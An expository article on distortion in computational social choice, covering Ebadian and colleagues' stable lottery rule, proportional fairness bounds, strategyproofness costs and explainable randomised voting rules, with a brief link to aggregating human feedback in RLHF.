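# Soroush Ebadian's work on distortion in voting and what it implies for aggregating human feedback

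## What is lost when votes record only an order of preference

In voting theory, distortion measures how much collective benefit a group can lose because its members report only which options they prefer, and not how strongly. The concept belongs to computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. Soroush Ebadian worked on it as a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, often with the computer scientist Nisarg Shah. The university's *Student Alumni* page now lists Ebadian as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024; first presented in 2022) established the best distortion guarantee any voting rule can give from rankings alone, to within a constant factor.

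The question matters for AI because a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to people's comparisons of AI outputs and then trains the AI to score well on that model. Like ranked votes, these comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not whether the difference is trivial or decisive. Evi Micha, a co-author of Ebadian's, names RLHF as one application of research on aggregating preferences.

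### Orders, strengths and lotteries

Ordinal preferences record only the order in which a voter ranks the alternatives, while cardinal preferences, or utilities, assign each alternative a number and so also record the size of the gaps between them. An alternative's social welfare is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. If the utilities were known, finding the alternative with the highest social welfare would take only addition, but rankings do not contain enough information to do this.

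Suppose half the voters rank alternative a above b and the other half rank b above a. The votes give no reason to prefer either alternative, so a rule that must choose one winner might choose a. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes utilities that could have produced these votes. The supporters of a may hardly care, with a utility of about 1/2 for either alternative, while the supporters of b have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. With n voters, the social welfare, or total utility, is then about n/4 for a and 3n/4 for b. The rule has achieved about a third of the possible welfare, and no other way of using the same votes could have identified b as the better choice.

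Under the same utilities, a fair coin toss would do better, with an expected total utility of n/2, two thirds of the best possible. This is why much of the field studies randomised voting rules, which turn the rankings into a probability for each alternative (a lottery) instead of a single winner. A voter's utility for a lottery is the expected utility of its result. For readers uneasy about deciding elections by chance, the probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time.

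### The definition

Procaccia and Rosenschein named this loss "distortion" and defined it formally in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006). They had in mind software agents, which usually have an exact utility for each candidate, voting in elections that use only their orderings. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues applied the idea to people in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012, with a fuller version in 2015), arguing that people find it much easier to rank alternatives than to put numbers on them.

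The definition has three layers. Take first a lottery and one particular set of utilities. The ratio between them is

highest social welfare of any alternative ÷ expected social welfare of the lottery.

A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 3 means that the group got a third of what it could have had. The distortion of a lottery on a given set of rankings is the largest ratio over all utilities consistent with those rankings, meaning that no voter ranks one alternative above another that has a higher utility for that voter. The distortion of a rule is the largest distortion that its lotteries reach over all possible rankings, with any number of voters, and it depends on the number of alternatives, m.

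Most theorems describe only how distortion grows with the number of candidates, m. A distortion of O(√m) is at most some constant times √m, Ω(√m) is at least some constant times √m, and Θ(√m) is both. This notation omits the constant, which matters little when comparing √m with m² for large m but quite a lot when a committee has four candidates.

### Three voters, three alternatives

Ebadian and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small election. Voter 1 ranks a1 over a2 over a3, voter 2 ranks a2 over a1 over a3, and voter 3 ranks a1 over a3 over a2. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit these rankings (a voter with equal utilities may break the tie either way).

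| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | a1: 1/2, a2: 1/3, a3: 1/6 | a1: 1/2, a2: 1/2, a3: 0 | 1/3 for each |
| Second set | a1: 1/2, a2: 1/2, a3: 0 | a1: 0, a2: 1, a3: 0 | 1/3 for each |

One lottery picks a1 with probability 1/2 and each of the other alternatives with probability 1/4. Under the first set of utilities, a1 is the best alternative, with a social welfare of 4/3. The lottery's expected welfare is 13/12, so the ratio is about 1.23. Under the second set, a2 is best with 11/6, and the lottery's expected welfare is 23/24, so the ratio is about 1.91. No other utilities that fit the votes and add up to 1 for each voter give a higher ratio, so this lottery's distortion is about 1.91.

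A better lottery picks a1 with probability 10/17 (about 0.59), a2 with probability 7/17 (about 0.41) and never a3. It guarantees a ratio of at most 17/11 (about 1.54) whatever the true utilities are. These probabilities balance two possible cases. In the first, voter 2 cares only about a2 and the other two are indifferent, so a2 is best, with a total utility of 5/3. In the second, voters 1 and 3 care only about a1 and voter 2 is indifferent, so a1 is best, with a total utility of 7/3. Raising the probability of a1 worsens the ratio in the first case and improves it in the second. At 10/17, both ratios equal 17/11.

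The group does worse when it must choose a single winner without a lottery. In *Distortion in Social Choice & Beyond*, Shah (2022) works through this case for the same rankings and finds that a1 is the safest choice, with a distortion of 2.5.

### Putting voters on one scale

That example assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Without some assumption of this kind, rankings are nearly worthless as evidence about social welfare, as Boutilier and colleagues argue. Suppose that each of the m alternatives is somebody's first choice. Any lottery gives at least one alternative a probability of 1/m or less. Now let one voter who ranks that alternative first have an enormous utility for it, and let all other utilities be negligible. The group gets about 1/m of the possible welfare, so the distortion is of order m. But a rule that ignores the votes and picks uniformly at random chooses the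 best alternative with probability 1/m, so its distortion is never more than m, and using the ballots can improve on this worst case by only a constant factor.

The two standard scales are unit-sum, in which each voter's utilities add up to 1, and unit-range, in which each voter's highest utility is 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) describes unit-sum as the most widely used and defines unit-range more strictly, also requiring each voter's lowest utility to be 0. The 2022 guarantee does not need that extra condition.

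The choice between the unit-sum and unit-range scales can change which alternative counts as best. In an example with ten alternatives and five voters, one voter values only a. The other four each value b and four other alternatives equally, and value nothing else. On the unit-sum scale, each of the four gives b 1/5, so b totals 0.8 and loses to a, which has 1. On the unit-range scale, b totals 4 and beats a, which still has 1. Unit-sum in effect gives less weight per alternative to voters who like many alternatives.

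So a scale is a moral assumption about how to compare people, and critics object to it for that reason. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, traces the objection to the economist Lionel Robbins, who in the 1930s questioned whether one person's utility can be compared with another's at all. Boutilier and colleagues accept that the comparison is not valid in every setting. They note that choices between gambles can reveal how strongly one person prefers one thing to another, but offer little basis for comparing two people.

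Aziz collects seven defences of putting voters' utilities on a common scale. One is technical, namely that no reasonable guarantee is possible without it. The most attractive treats the scale as a rule of fairness, giving everyone one unit of utility to distribute across the options, much as everyone gets one vote. That is a respectable principle for elections, but it concerns voters' influence rather than how much good an outcome does. Under it, if a town votes on where to put a rubbish tip, the family next door to the site and a household ten miles away count as having the same amount at stake.

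Aziz adds an argument of his own that doesn't compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose an outcome has distortion d on the common scale. Then no other outcome can multiply every voter's utility by more than d, because total welfare would also rise by more than a factor of d. This limit still holds if each voter's utilities are rescaled separately, since rescaling doesn't change the ratios. The argument is correct, but the guarantee is fairly weak. Giving one voter their favourite alternative and ignoring everybody else also satisfies it, because that voter's utility cannot rise at all.

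Ebadian and colleagues reply differently, with a theorem that depends less on the exact scale. Their main guarantee holds for what they call balanced utilities: no voter has a utility above 1 for any alternative, and each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. Both unit-sum and unit-range utilities satisfy these conditions. So do approval utilities, where each alternative is worth either 1 or 0 to a voter and at least one is worth 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't require a choice between the two standard scales, and different voters may even be on different ones. But it still excludes by assumption the voter described earlier, whose enormous utility made every rule perform badly, so it won't reassure anyone who thinks such voters exist and ought to prevail.

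Other researchers drop the common scale and instead place voters and alternatives as points in a space, where a more distant winner is worse for the voter. They judge a rule by how low it keeps the total distance from the voters to the winner. Under that assumption, the best rule with a single winner has a distortion of 3, however many alternatives there are. The size of the loss evidently depends heavily on what one assumes about the utilities behind the votes.

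### What was known before 2022

For unit-sum utilities, researchers had shown that the best deterministic rules, which name a single winner, have a distortion of order m², where m is the number of alternatives. Plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places, achieves this. At least n/m of the n voters rank its winner first, and each of them has a utility of at least 1/m for their favourite, so the winner's social welfare is at least n/m². No alternative's social welfare can exceed n, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

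An example with ten alternatives and 90 voters shows why no deterministic rule does substantially better. The voters form nine groups of ten, each group has its own favourite, and everyone ranks the tenth alternative second. If the rule elects the tenth, voters may have cared only about their favourites, in which case the winner gives nobody any utility. If the rule elects one group's favourite, that group may be indifferent, with a utility of 0.1 for every alternative, while the other 80 voters split their utility evenly between their top two. The winner's social welfare is then 1, against 41 for the tenth alternative.

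Lotteries reduce the loss, but Boutilier and colleagues proved that they cannot reduce it below order √m with m alternatives. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and ten groups of ten voters, and each group has a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of those ten favourites a probability of 1/10 or less. Suppose also that this group values only its favourite and that the other 90 voters are indifferent among all the alternatives. That favourite then has a social welfare of 10.9 and every other alternative has 0.9, so the lottery's expected welfare is at most 1.9, which is worse than the optimum by a factor of more than 5.7. For general m, the same construction gives a factor of at least √m/3.

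Both constructions place a group with strong preferences among indifferent voters, where the rule favors that group least. Real electorates need not look like that, and Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model "certainly the least practical" of the three they study. The Borda count performs very differently depending on the model. It gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second and so on, and elects the alternative with the most points. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that its distortion is unbounded. Yet if every utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, Boutilier and colleagues prove that no rule has higher expected welfare than Borda. In their experiments, which included a real data set, its expected distortion was very low. A distortion bound guards against the worst case when nothing is known about the utilities, but people who know something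 about them can often do better.

Boutilier and colleagues built a randomised rule with distortion O(√m · log* m). The factor log* m is the number of times one must take a logarithm, starting from m, before the result is 1 or less. It grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is only 4 for m = 65,536. The gap was therefore already closed for practical purposes, and Anshelevich and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the problem was "effectively" settled. However, Ebadian and colleagues call the rule "intricate and artificial".

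Boutilier and colleagues had also shown how to compute, for any given set of rankings, the lottery with the lowest possible distortion, but they could not prove that the distortion of this optimal rule always stays within a constant multiple of √m. Ebadian and colleagues proved it in 2022 using a new rule they built from stable lotteries, a tool for choosing representative committees.

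## A lottery that gives the best possible guarantee from rankings

In the worst cases described so far, the rule neglects the favourite of a group that turns out to care a great deal. To guard against this, Ebadian and colleagues design a rule that leaves no large group without an alternative it ranks highly. They aim for high total welfare through fair representation, using tools from research on electing committees.

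### Stable committees and stable lotteries

Suppose n voters elect a committee of k alternatives. If each seat represents an equal share of the voters, a group of n/k voters is large enough to claim one. A committee is stable if, for every alternative outside it, fewer than n/k voters prefer that alternative to all the members. With 100 voters and two seats, for example, fewer than 50 voters may prefer any one outside alternative to both members.

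Jiang, Munagala and Wang showed in 2020 that some elections have no stable committee. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that every election has a stable lottery, which is a weaker requirement. A stable lottery picks a committee of size k at random so that, for every alternative, the expected number of voters who prefer it to every member of the committee is below n/k. A particular committee may still leave n/k or more voters preferring the same alternative, because the limit applies only to the average.

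The proof that a stable lottery exists treats the problem as a game. A defender picks a committee of k alternatives and an attacker picks one alternative. The attacker scores a point for every voter who prefers the attacker's alternative to every member of the committee. Both players may randomise. A stable lottery is a strategy for the defender that keeps the attacker's expected score below n/k, whatever the attacker does.

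By von Neumann's minimax theorem, neither player in such a game does worse by announcing their lottery first, so it is enough to find a good reply for a defender who already knows the attacker's lottery. The defender can draw k alternatives independently from that same lottery and fill any seats left empty by duplicates with arbitrary alternatives. Each voter then compares k + 1 draws from the same lottery, k of them the defender's and one the attacker's. By symmetry, the attacker's draw is the voter's strict favourite with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Over n voters, the expected score is at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k.

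The small gap between n/(k + 1) and n/k lets an algorithm that solves the game only approximately find an exactly stable lottery. The algorithm runs in expected polynomial time, meaning its average running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the election.

### The rule in a small election

The stable lottery rule of Ebadian and colleagues uses committees of size √m. With probability 1/2, it draws a committee from a stable lottery and picks one member uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks uniformly from all m alternatives. An alternative's total probability is therefore

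(probability of a seat on the committee) ÷ (2√m) + 1 ÷ (2m).

In an example with four alternatives and 100 voters, committees have two members. Sixty voters rank the alternatives a1, a2, a3, a4 from best to worst, and the other forty rank them a3, a4, a2, a1. The committee {a1, a3} contains every voter's favourite, so it is stable. If the rule uses this committee, a1 and a3 each get probability 3/8, while a2 and a4 each get 1/8.

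But {a1, a2} is stable too, because only forty voters prefer a3 to both members, fewer than the fifty needed for a complaint. This committee gives a1 and a2 probability 3/8 each and leaves a3, the favourite of forty voters, with 1/8. Every committee that includes a1 is stable here. The rule's definition does not determine a single outcome, so anyone who implements it has to choose a stable lottery.

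That decision affects the possible loss when each voter's utilities sum to 1. With {a1, a3}, the worst case is that the sixty care only about a1 and the forty are indifferent. The social welfare of a1 is then 70 and the lottery's expected welfare is 32.5, a ratio of about 2.15. With {a1, a2}, the worst case is that the forty care only about a3 and the sixty are indifferent. The social welfare of a3 is then 55 and the lottery's expected welfare is 20, a ratio of 2.75. Choosing uniformly among all four alternatives is worse than either, with a ratio of up to 2.8.

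In this example, the rule gives a4 a probability of at least 1/8, even though all 100 voters rank a3 above a4. Ebadian and colleagues note that moving such probability to the better alternative does not raise the distortion.

### Why the loss is at most 2√m

Let a* be the alternative with the highest social welfare, and call that welfare W. Consider any committee of √m alternatives, and let V be the number of voters who prefer a* to all of its members. Each of these voters has a utility of at most 1 for a*. Every other voter likes some member at least as much as a*, so the members' social welfares sum to at least W − V.

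Now draw the committee from a stable lottery, so that V is below n/√m on average. Write A for the expected welfare of picking a random member of the committee. A random member provides on average 1/√m of the members' combined welfare, so

√m × A ≥ W − n/√m.

The uniform half of the rule makes up the shortfall. Each voter's utilities add up to at least 1, so a uniformly random alternative gives each voter at least 1/m on average. Write B for its expected welfare, which is at least n/m. Then n/√m is at most √m × B, and substituting this into the inequality gives

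√m × (A + B) ≥ W.

The rule's expected welfare is (A + B)/2, which is therefore at least W/(2√m), so the distortion is at most 2√m. The argument uses only the two conditions for balanced utilities.

A larger committee leaves fewer voters unrepresented but gives each member a smaller chance of winning. With committees of size k, the same steps give W ≤ k × A + (m/k) × B. Setting k = √m makes the factors k and m/k equal, which minimizes the larger of the two.

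The lottery needs its uniform half because the committee alone can fail completely. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and 90 voters, who each have a different favourite and all rank the other ten alternatives directly below it. Those ten form a stable committee, because only one voter prefers any given outsider to all of them. If the voters value only their favourites, choosing from the committee gives them zero welfare. The uniform half gives each favourite a probability of 1/200, which raises the expected welfare to 0.45, against 1 for the best alternative. The weight on the uniform part need not be 1/2. Any fixed positive share gives distortion of order √m, with a worse constant if the share is very small.

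### How close this is to the best possible

Boutilier and colleagues stated their lower bound for unit-sum utilities as √m/3, but Ebadian and colleagues point out that the same construction gives √m/2. With 100 alternatives, the stable lottery rule guarantees a distortion of at most 20, and no rule can guarantee less than 5. Shah and Peters (2023), in *Distortion in Social Choice & Beyond*, list the remaining factor-of-4 gap as an open question.

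For unit-range and approval utilities, Ebadian and colleagues needed a new construction. In a small example, 100 voters each have a different favourite and are divided into ten groups of ten, with a different second choice shared by each group, for a total of 110 alternatives. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten second choices a probability of 1/10 or less. If the voters in that group value their top two alternatives at 1 each, while everyone else values only their favourite, that second choice has a social welfare of 10 and no other alternative has more than 1. The lottery's expected welfare is then at most 1.9, so the loss is more than a factor of 5.

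The theorem adds little when there are few alternatives. Choosing an alternative uniformly at random already guarantees distortion of at most m, and the theorem's bound of 2√m is smaller only when m is greater than 4. At m = 4 both guarantees equal 4, and the lower bound of √m/2 is 1, which holds for any rule because distortion is always at least 1.

By definition, the optimal lottery that Boutilier and colleagues showed how to compute does at least as well as the stable lottery rule in every election. It therefore has the same 2√m guarantee and may be the better choice.

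*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026), a study of elections in which alternatives arrive one at a time, still gives √m as the order of the best guarantee for randomised rules. It notes that the stable lottery rule has a drawback in that setting, because adding an alternative can raise the probability that an existing one is chosen.

Stable lotteries are also used in the model that measures a voter's dissatisfaction by distance from the winner. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) generalises them to reach a distortion of 2.1248 in that model, where no randomised rule can get below 2.11264. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) adapts the stable lottery rule to alternatives described by d known features. If utilities are linear in those features and suitably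 normalised, the best distortion is of order √d, regardless of the number of alternatives.

### Proportional fairness

High total welfare is compatible with some voters getting nothing. Ebadian and colleagues therefore study a second objective, proportional fairness, which Kelly and co-authors devised in 1998 for communication networks. For a lottery x and known utilities, it is

PF(x) = the maximum over alternatives a of (1/n) × Σᵢ uᵢ(a)/uᵢ(x),

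where uᵢ(a) is voter i's utility for a, and uᵢ(x) is voter i's expected utility from the lottery. To calculate it, imagine replacing the lottery with a, work out the factor by which each voter's utility would change, and average these factors over the voters. The best possible value is 1. If the lottery gives some voter nothing when another alternative would give that voter something, the value is infinite.

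Each factor compares a voter's utility only with that same voter's utility. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a million changes nothing, so the results need no common scale and hold for all non-negative utilities. They hold even when one voter has enormous utility, a case in which every rule fails if the objective is total welfare. But they ignore how much that voter has at stake, which a utilitarian would want to measure.

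When a rule has only rankings, the relevant value is again the worst case over utilities that fit them. For a given alternative a, the worst case is that each voter values a and everything they rank above it equally, and values nothing else. Switching from the lottery to a would then multiply a voter's utility by 1/p, where p is the probability that the lottery picks an alternative the voter ranks at least as high as a. The overall worst case is therefore the average of 1/p over the voters, for whichever alternative makes that average highest.

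In the election with 60 and 40 voters, the committee {a1, a3} led to probabilities of 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The highest average is for a1. The sixty voters who rank it first have p = 3/8 and a factor of 8/3, and the forty who rank it last have p = 1 and a factor of 1, so the average is 2. With {a1, a2}, the highest average is for a3, whose forty supporters have p = 1/8 and a factor of 8, which brings the average to about 3.89. The two committees differ modestly in their worst-case loss of welfare, but by almost a factor of two in proportional fairness.

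Ebadian and colleagues prove that some lottery always achieves a value of at most 2(1 + ln 2m), where ln is the natural logarithm. They again use the minimax theorem. An attacker announces a lottery over alternatives, and the defender replies by following that lottery half the time and choosing uniformly the other half. Go down one voter's ranking and keep a running total of the defender's probabilities. The attacker's expected gain from this voter is at most twice the sum, over all ranks, of

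(probability added at this rank) ÷ (running total so far).

Such a sum grows like the logarithm of the running total. The total starts at 1/(2m) or more and ends at 1, so the sum is at most 1 + ln(2m).

The proof shows that a good lottery exists but doesn't construct one. The worst-case value is a convex function of the lottery's probabilities, though, so standard optimisation methods can find a lottery arbitrarily close to the best. With 100 alternatives, the bound is about 12.6. Uniform choice guarantees m here too, so the logarithmic bound is smaller only when there are at least eight alternatives.

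The matching lower bound uses an election in which voters agree more at lower ranks. With 15 alternatives and eight voters, for example, all the first choices are different, four alternatives share the second places, two share the third, and everyone has the same fourth choice. The voters may value only their first choice, or their top two, three or four equally. The best lottery spreads its probability over eight alternatives if only first choices count, but always picks the common fourth choice if the top four count. A rule that uses only rankings has to divide its probability among these cases, and in at least one it falls short by a factor of more than 2. Larger versions with m alternatives give a lower bound of ½ log₂ m. For about a million alternatives, the best guarantee therefore lies between 10 and roughly 31.

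This logarithmic guarantee comes from a different rule than the stable lottery rule. Ebadian and colleagues also analyse a close relative of the stable lottery rule that uses a single approximately stable committee, but they bound its proportional fairness only by order √m. Someone who wants both guarantees can toss a fair coin to choose between the stable lottery rule and the proportionally fair one. Each voter then gets at least half the expected utility that either rule would provide, so both bounds at most double.

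### Nash welfare and shares of a budget

Proportional fairness also limits distortion for other measures of fairness, including Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the voters' utilities, which falls sharply if anyone gets almost nothing. The ratio of Nash welfare between two outcomes is the geometric mean of the voters' utility ratios. That is at most the ordinary average of those ratios, which proportional fairness limits. The same lottery therefore has a distortion of at most 2(1 + ln 2m) for Nash welfare.

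When Ebadian and colleagues first presented these results in 2022, they could not rule out a constant distortion for Nash welfare. The journal version does so using the election in which agreement increases further down the rankings, which an anonymous reviewer suggested. It shows that the best possible distortion is of order log m.

The lottery's probabilities can also be read as shares of a budget, with any group of voters free to leave with its proportional part of the money. An outcome is in the α-core if no group could use its part to give every member at least α times their current utility, and at least one member more than that. In the election with 60 and 40 voters, suppose everyone values only their favourite. Under {a1, a2}, 1/8 of the budget goes to a3, the favourite of the 40. If they left with their 40%, they could spend 3.2 times as much on it. Under {a1, a3}, they would gain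 less than 7% by leaving, but the 60 could still spend 1.6 times as much on a1.

A lottery with proportional fairness α is in the α-core. If a group could raise its members' utilities by more than a factor of α using only its share of the budget, spending the whole budget the same way would raise them enough to push the average factor over all voters above α. The logarithmic guarantee therefore also holds for the core, for which Ebadian and colleagues prove a lower bound of ⅛ log₂ m.

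If the utilities were known, α = 1 would be achievable. Rankings alone cannot guarantee it, even with three voters, two of whom rank a1 first and one a2. If all three value only their favourites, a1 must get exactly two thirds of the budget and a2 one third. But the rankings could be the same if the supporter of a2 were indifferent between the two. All three could then leave together and spend the whole budget on a1, which would help two of them and hurt nobody.

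If fairness means maximising the utility of the worst-off voter, logarithmic distortion is no longer possible. The best distortion is then of order m for both unit-sum and approval utilities, and choosing an alternative uniformly at random achieves it.

### What strategyproofness costs

So far we have assumed that voters report their true rankings. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting. The table lists the best guarantees, up to constant factors, with and without strategyproofness.

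| Objective | Any rule | Strategyproof rules |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, unit-sum | √m | √(m log m) |
| Total welfare, unit-range | √m | m^(2/3) |
| Proportional fairness | log m | at least √m, at most √(m log m) |

Requiring strategyproofness worsens the best possible guarantee for unit-sum welfare by only a factor of √(log m), as Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh proved in 2018. Ebadian and colleagues show that the loss is far larger for proportional fairness, where the guarantee grows at least as fast as √m, compared with log m without the requirement.

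The reason is that strategyproof rules are very restricted. Barberà proved in 1978 that every strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is a mixture of two methods. One gives points by rank and picks each alternative with probability proportional to its points. The other draws two alternatives at random and decides between them by how many voters prefer each, so under it no alternative wins with probability above 2/m.

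Suppose every voter ranks the same alternative in 20th place, and the other alternatives rotate evenly through the remaining places. If voters value their top 20 equally and nothing else, this common alternative satisfies everyone completely, and a fair rule should give it a high probability. A points rule can give it only the share of points reserved for 20th place. The same problem arises at every other rank. To guarantee proportional fairness α, the share for rank r must be at least about 1/α − r/m. Over all ranks, these shares add up to about m/(2α²), which cannot exceed 1, so α must be at least about √(m/2). The bound also holds for rules that treat voters or alternatives unequally, because averaging such a rule over all relabellings of voters and alternatives gives an equal-treatment rule that is no worse.

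Unit-sum utilities make the problem much milder. A voter's 20th choice can then be worth at most 1/20, because each of the 19 alternatives above it is worth at least as much. In general, an alternative in place r can be worth at most 1/r. The harmonic rule of Boutilier and colleagues gives alternatives points in proportion to this maximum, uses those points to choose half the time, and chooses uniformly otherwise. It is strategyproof and achieves the √(m log m) distortion in the table without computing a stable lottery.

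## Simpler rules and exact losses with few options

The harmonic rule is also far easier to explain to voters than the stable lottery rule, which relies on a theorem about two-player games to find its committees. An organiser who wants people to accept the result of a lottery may care more about ease of explanation than about a factor of √(log m). Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, ask how low distortion can be if people must be able to understand the procedure.

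Ebadian and his coauthors call a rule explainable if an organiser can describe its whole procedure in a sentence or two. They argue that justifying single outcomes afterwards is a poor substitute, because such justifications can hide bias. They also think lotteries suit automated systems, which make many small decisions, better than political elections, which are rare and important. One of their examples is a system that Lee and colleagues built to distribute food donations by Borda count. The people involved valued being able to see how it produced its recommendations.

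### Points as chances of winning

The points rules from the discussion of strategyproofness, known as randomised positional scoring rules, are one explainable family. An organiser can run such a rule by drawing one voter at random, then drawing a rank with probability proportional to its points, and choosing the alternative that the voter put at that rank. Voters have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if its voter is drawn, and that voter then does best by having put better alternatives in the ranks with more points.

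The choice of points matters a great deal. The table gives the order of the distortion for unit-sum utilities and m alternatives.

| Points | Distortion |
|---|---|
| 1 for first place only (plurality) | m√m |
| m − 1, m − 2, …, 0 (Borda) | m^(5/4) |
| 1 for every place but the last (veto) | m |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/m (harmonic) | √m · log m |
| Harmonic points half the time, uniform choice otherwise | √(m log m) |

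The last row is the harmonic rule of Boutilier and colleagues. Ebadian and colleagues later call it the Golden Rule and keep the name "harmonic" for the lottery that uses the points alone. Randomised scoring rules are all strategyproof, so none has a distortion of lower order than the Golden Rule's.

With plurality or Borda points, the guarantee is worse than uniform choice's guarantee of m. Suppose 100 voters rank 100 alternatives, and fifty of the alternatives are each the first choice of two voters. Everyone ranks the same alternative second and the other 49 first choices at the bottom. The ten voters who support five of the first choices value their top two equally and nothing else, while the other ninety value their top 51 equally and nothing else. The common second choice then has a social welfare of about 6.8. Randomised plurality, better known as random dictatorship, never picks it,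 and its expected welfare is only 0.135, a fiftieth of the maximum. Uniform choice would give an expected welfare of 1.

Harmonic points avoid this failure because an alternative that a voter ranks in place r can be worth at most 1/r to that voter. So the best alternative's total points, S, are at least its social welfare. Each of the n voters gives out H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m points, and H grows like the logarithm of m. These facts imply two limits on the distortion.

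- The best alternative wins with probability S/(nH), so the distortion is at most nH/S.
- Every alternative wins with probability at least 1/(mH), so the expected welfare is at least n/(mH) and the distortion is at most S × mH/n.

The product of the two limits is mH² whatever S is, so the smaller one is at most H√m. Choosing an option uniformly at random half the time doubles the first limit but replaces the second with S × 2m/n. The product becomes 4mH, so the distortion is at most 2√(mH).

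Ebadian and colleagues also analyse k-approval, which gives one point to each of a voter's top k alternatives. Its distortion falls from order m√m at k = 1 to order m at k = m^(1/3) and stays there until k = √m. It then rises back to order m√m by k = m/2, and falls to m at k = m, where every alternative gets the same points. An organiser who guesses at a reasonable k could therefore easily pick a bad one.

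These bounds are for the worst possible votes, and the order of the rules changes in simulated elections. Ebadian and colleagues drew rankings from the Mallows model, in which every ballot is a noisy copy of one common ranking, for 100 voters and 5 to 50 alternatives. They still assumed the worst utilities consistent with each set of votes. Random dictatorship has the highest bound in the table, but it beat all four deterministic rules tested at almost every noise level and number of alternatives. When the ballots were pure noise, the randomised scoring rules did best overall. The simulations give a reason to prefer a simple lottery to a deterministic rule, but the best lottery depended on how much the voters agreed.

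### Drawing from a shortlist

The other explainable family of rules uses the votes to shortlist k alternatives, then picks one of them uniformly at random. In the simulations, shortlists of five or fewer worked best unless the ballots were close to pure noise. When voters mostly agreed and there were many alternatives, every rule tested with a shortlist of three beat every deterministic rule.

In the worst case, though, the obvious ways to choose a shortlist fail. Suppose seven voters have seven different favourites among ten alternatives but agree on their second, third and fourth choices. A shortlist of the three alternatives with the most Borda points then contains only the three they agree on. If the voters value only their favourites, none of them gets any value from the shortlist, so the distortion is unbounded.

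Ebadian and colleagues prove that no method of choosing the shortlist can reach distortion of order √m. If everyone has the same favourite and values nothing else, a shortlist of k gives that favourite at most a 1/k chance of winning, so the distortion is at least k. A short list leaves out too many alternatives, which makes the distortion at least of order m²/k². For any k, at least one of these bounds is of order m^(2/3) or more. The best shortlist rule they found has distortion of order m^(4/5), but it is hard to call simple. It combines an approximately stable committee with the most popular first choices and a third group that an algorithm selects. It also needs a shortlist of order m^(4/5), which is about 250 for 1,000 alternatives, ignoring constants.

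*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) studies a similar idea in the model that measures dissatisfaction by distance. The organiser publishes a roster of fixed size and draws the winner from it, with each entry equally likely to be drawn. A candidate may appear on the roster more than once, so some candidates can have a better chance of winning.

### The best lottery for the votes actually cast

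An organiser who doesn't need a simple procedure can compute the lottery with the lowest distortion for the votes cast. Boutilier and colleagues did this with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints. For n voters and m alternatives, their program has on the order of nm² variables and constraints. *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, first presented in 2024 by Ebadian and colleagues, reduces this to order nm.

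The reduction relies on the fact that, for any lottery and any set of rankings, there is a worst case in which each voter values some number of their top-ranked alternatives equally and all the others at zero. That number may differ between voters.

To see why, suppose we want to know whether a lottery's distortion exceeds some number d. It does if, for some alternative a, the following differences add up to more than zero over all voters:

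(voter's utility for a) − d × (voter's expected utility from the lottery).

Each voter's utilities affect only that voter's difference, so we can look for the worst utilities one voter at a time. Any unit-sum utilities that fit a ranking are a weighted average of top-group patterns. For example, utilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are 20% of (1, 0, 0), 20% of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 60% of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The voter's difference is the same weighted average of the differences under the three patterns. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so at least one pattern is at least as bad as the original utilities.

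Each voter therefore presents m cases instead of infinitely many. If the top group has size r, the voter's difference for alternative a is

(1/r) × (1 if a is in the group, otherwise 0, minus d × the probability that the lottery picks from the group).

The program must find the smallest d, and a matching lottery, for which the voters' largest differences add up to at most zero for every alternative. This is not linear, because d multiplies probabilities that are also unknown. Ebadian and colleagues avoid these products by treating d times each probability as a single unknown. The probabilities add up to 1, so the new unknowns add up to d, and the program minimises their sum. Dividing each unknown by that sum gives the lottery. With running totals and running maximums along each ranking, the program doesn't need a separate constraint for every voter, alternative and group size.

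On synthetic elections with 1,000 voters and 30 to 50 alternatives, the new program was usually 10 to 30 times as fast as the old one. The old program did better on single-peaked preferences, where voters and alternatives lie on a line and voters prefer closer alternatives. There it was faster than the new program with 10 or 20 alternatives and finished even with 60. On all other synthetic elections with 60 alternatives, the old program failed to finish within three hours, while the new one took less than 150 seconds. Ebadian and colleagues also ran both programs on 7,742 real sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The median time fell from 52 seconds to 0.84 seconds, although the new program took more than an hour on five elections.

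They describe this method as conceptually simpler than the stable lottery rule, which is fair from a programmer's point of view. An organiser could state its aim in one sentence, but voters would have to trust the software to calculate the probabilities. It also cannot be strategyproof when there are many alternatives, because its distortion is of order √m and no strategyproof rule achieves that. For people who prefer to keep their current rule, the same paper gives a faster algorithm that finds the exact distortion of any lottery on a given set of votes without a linear program.

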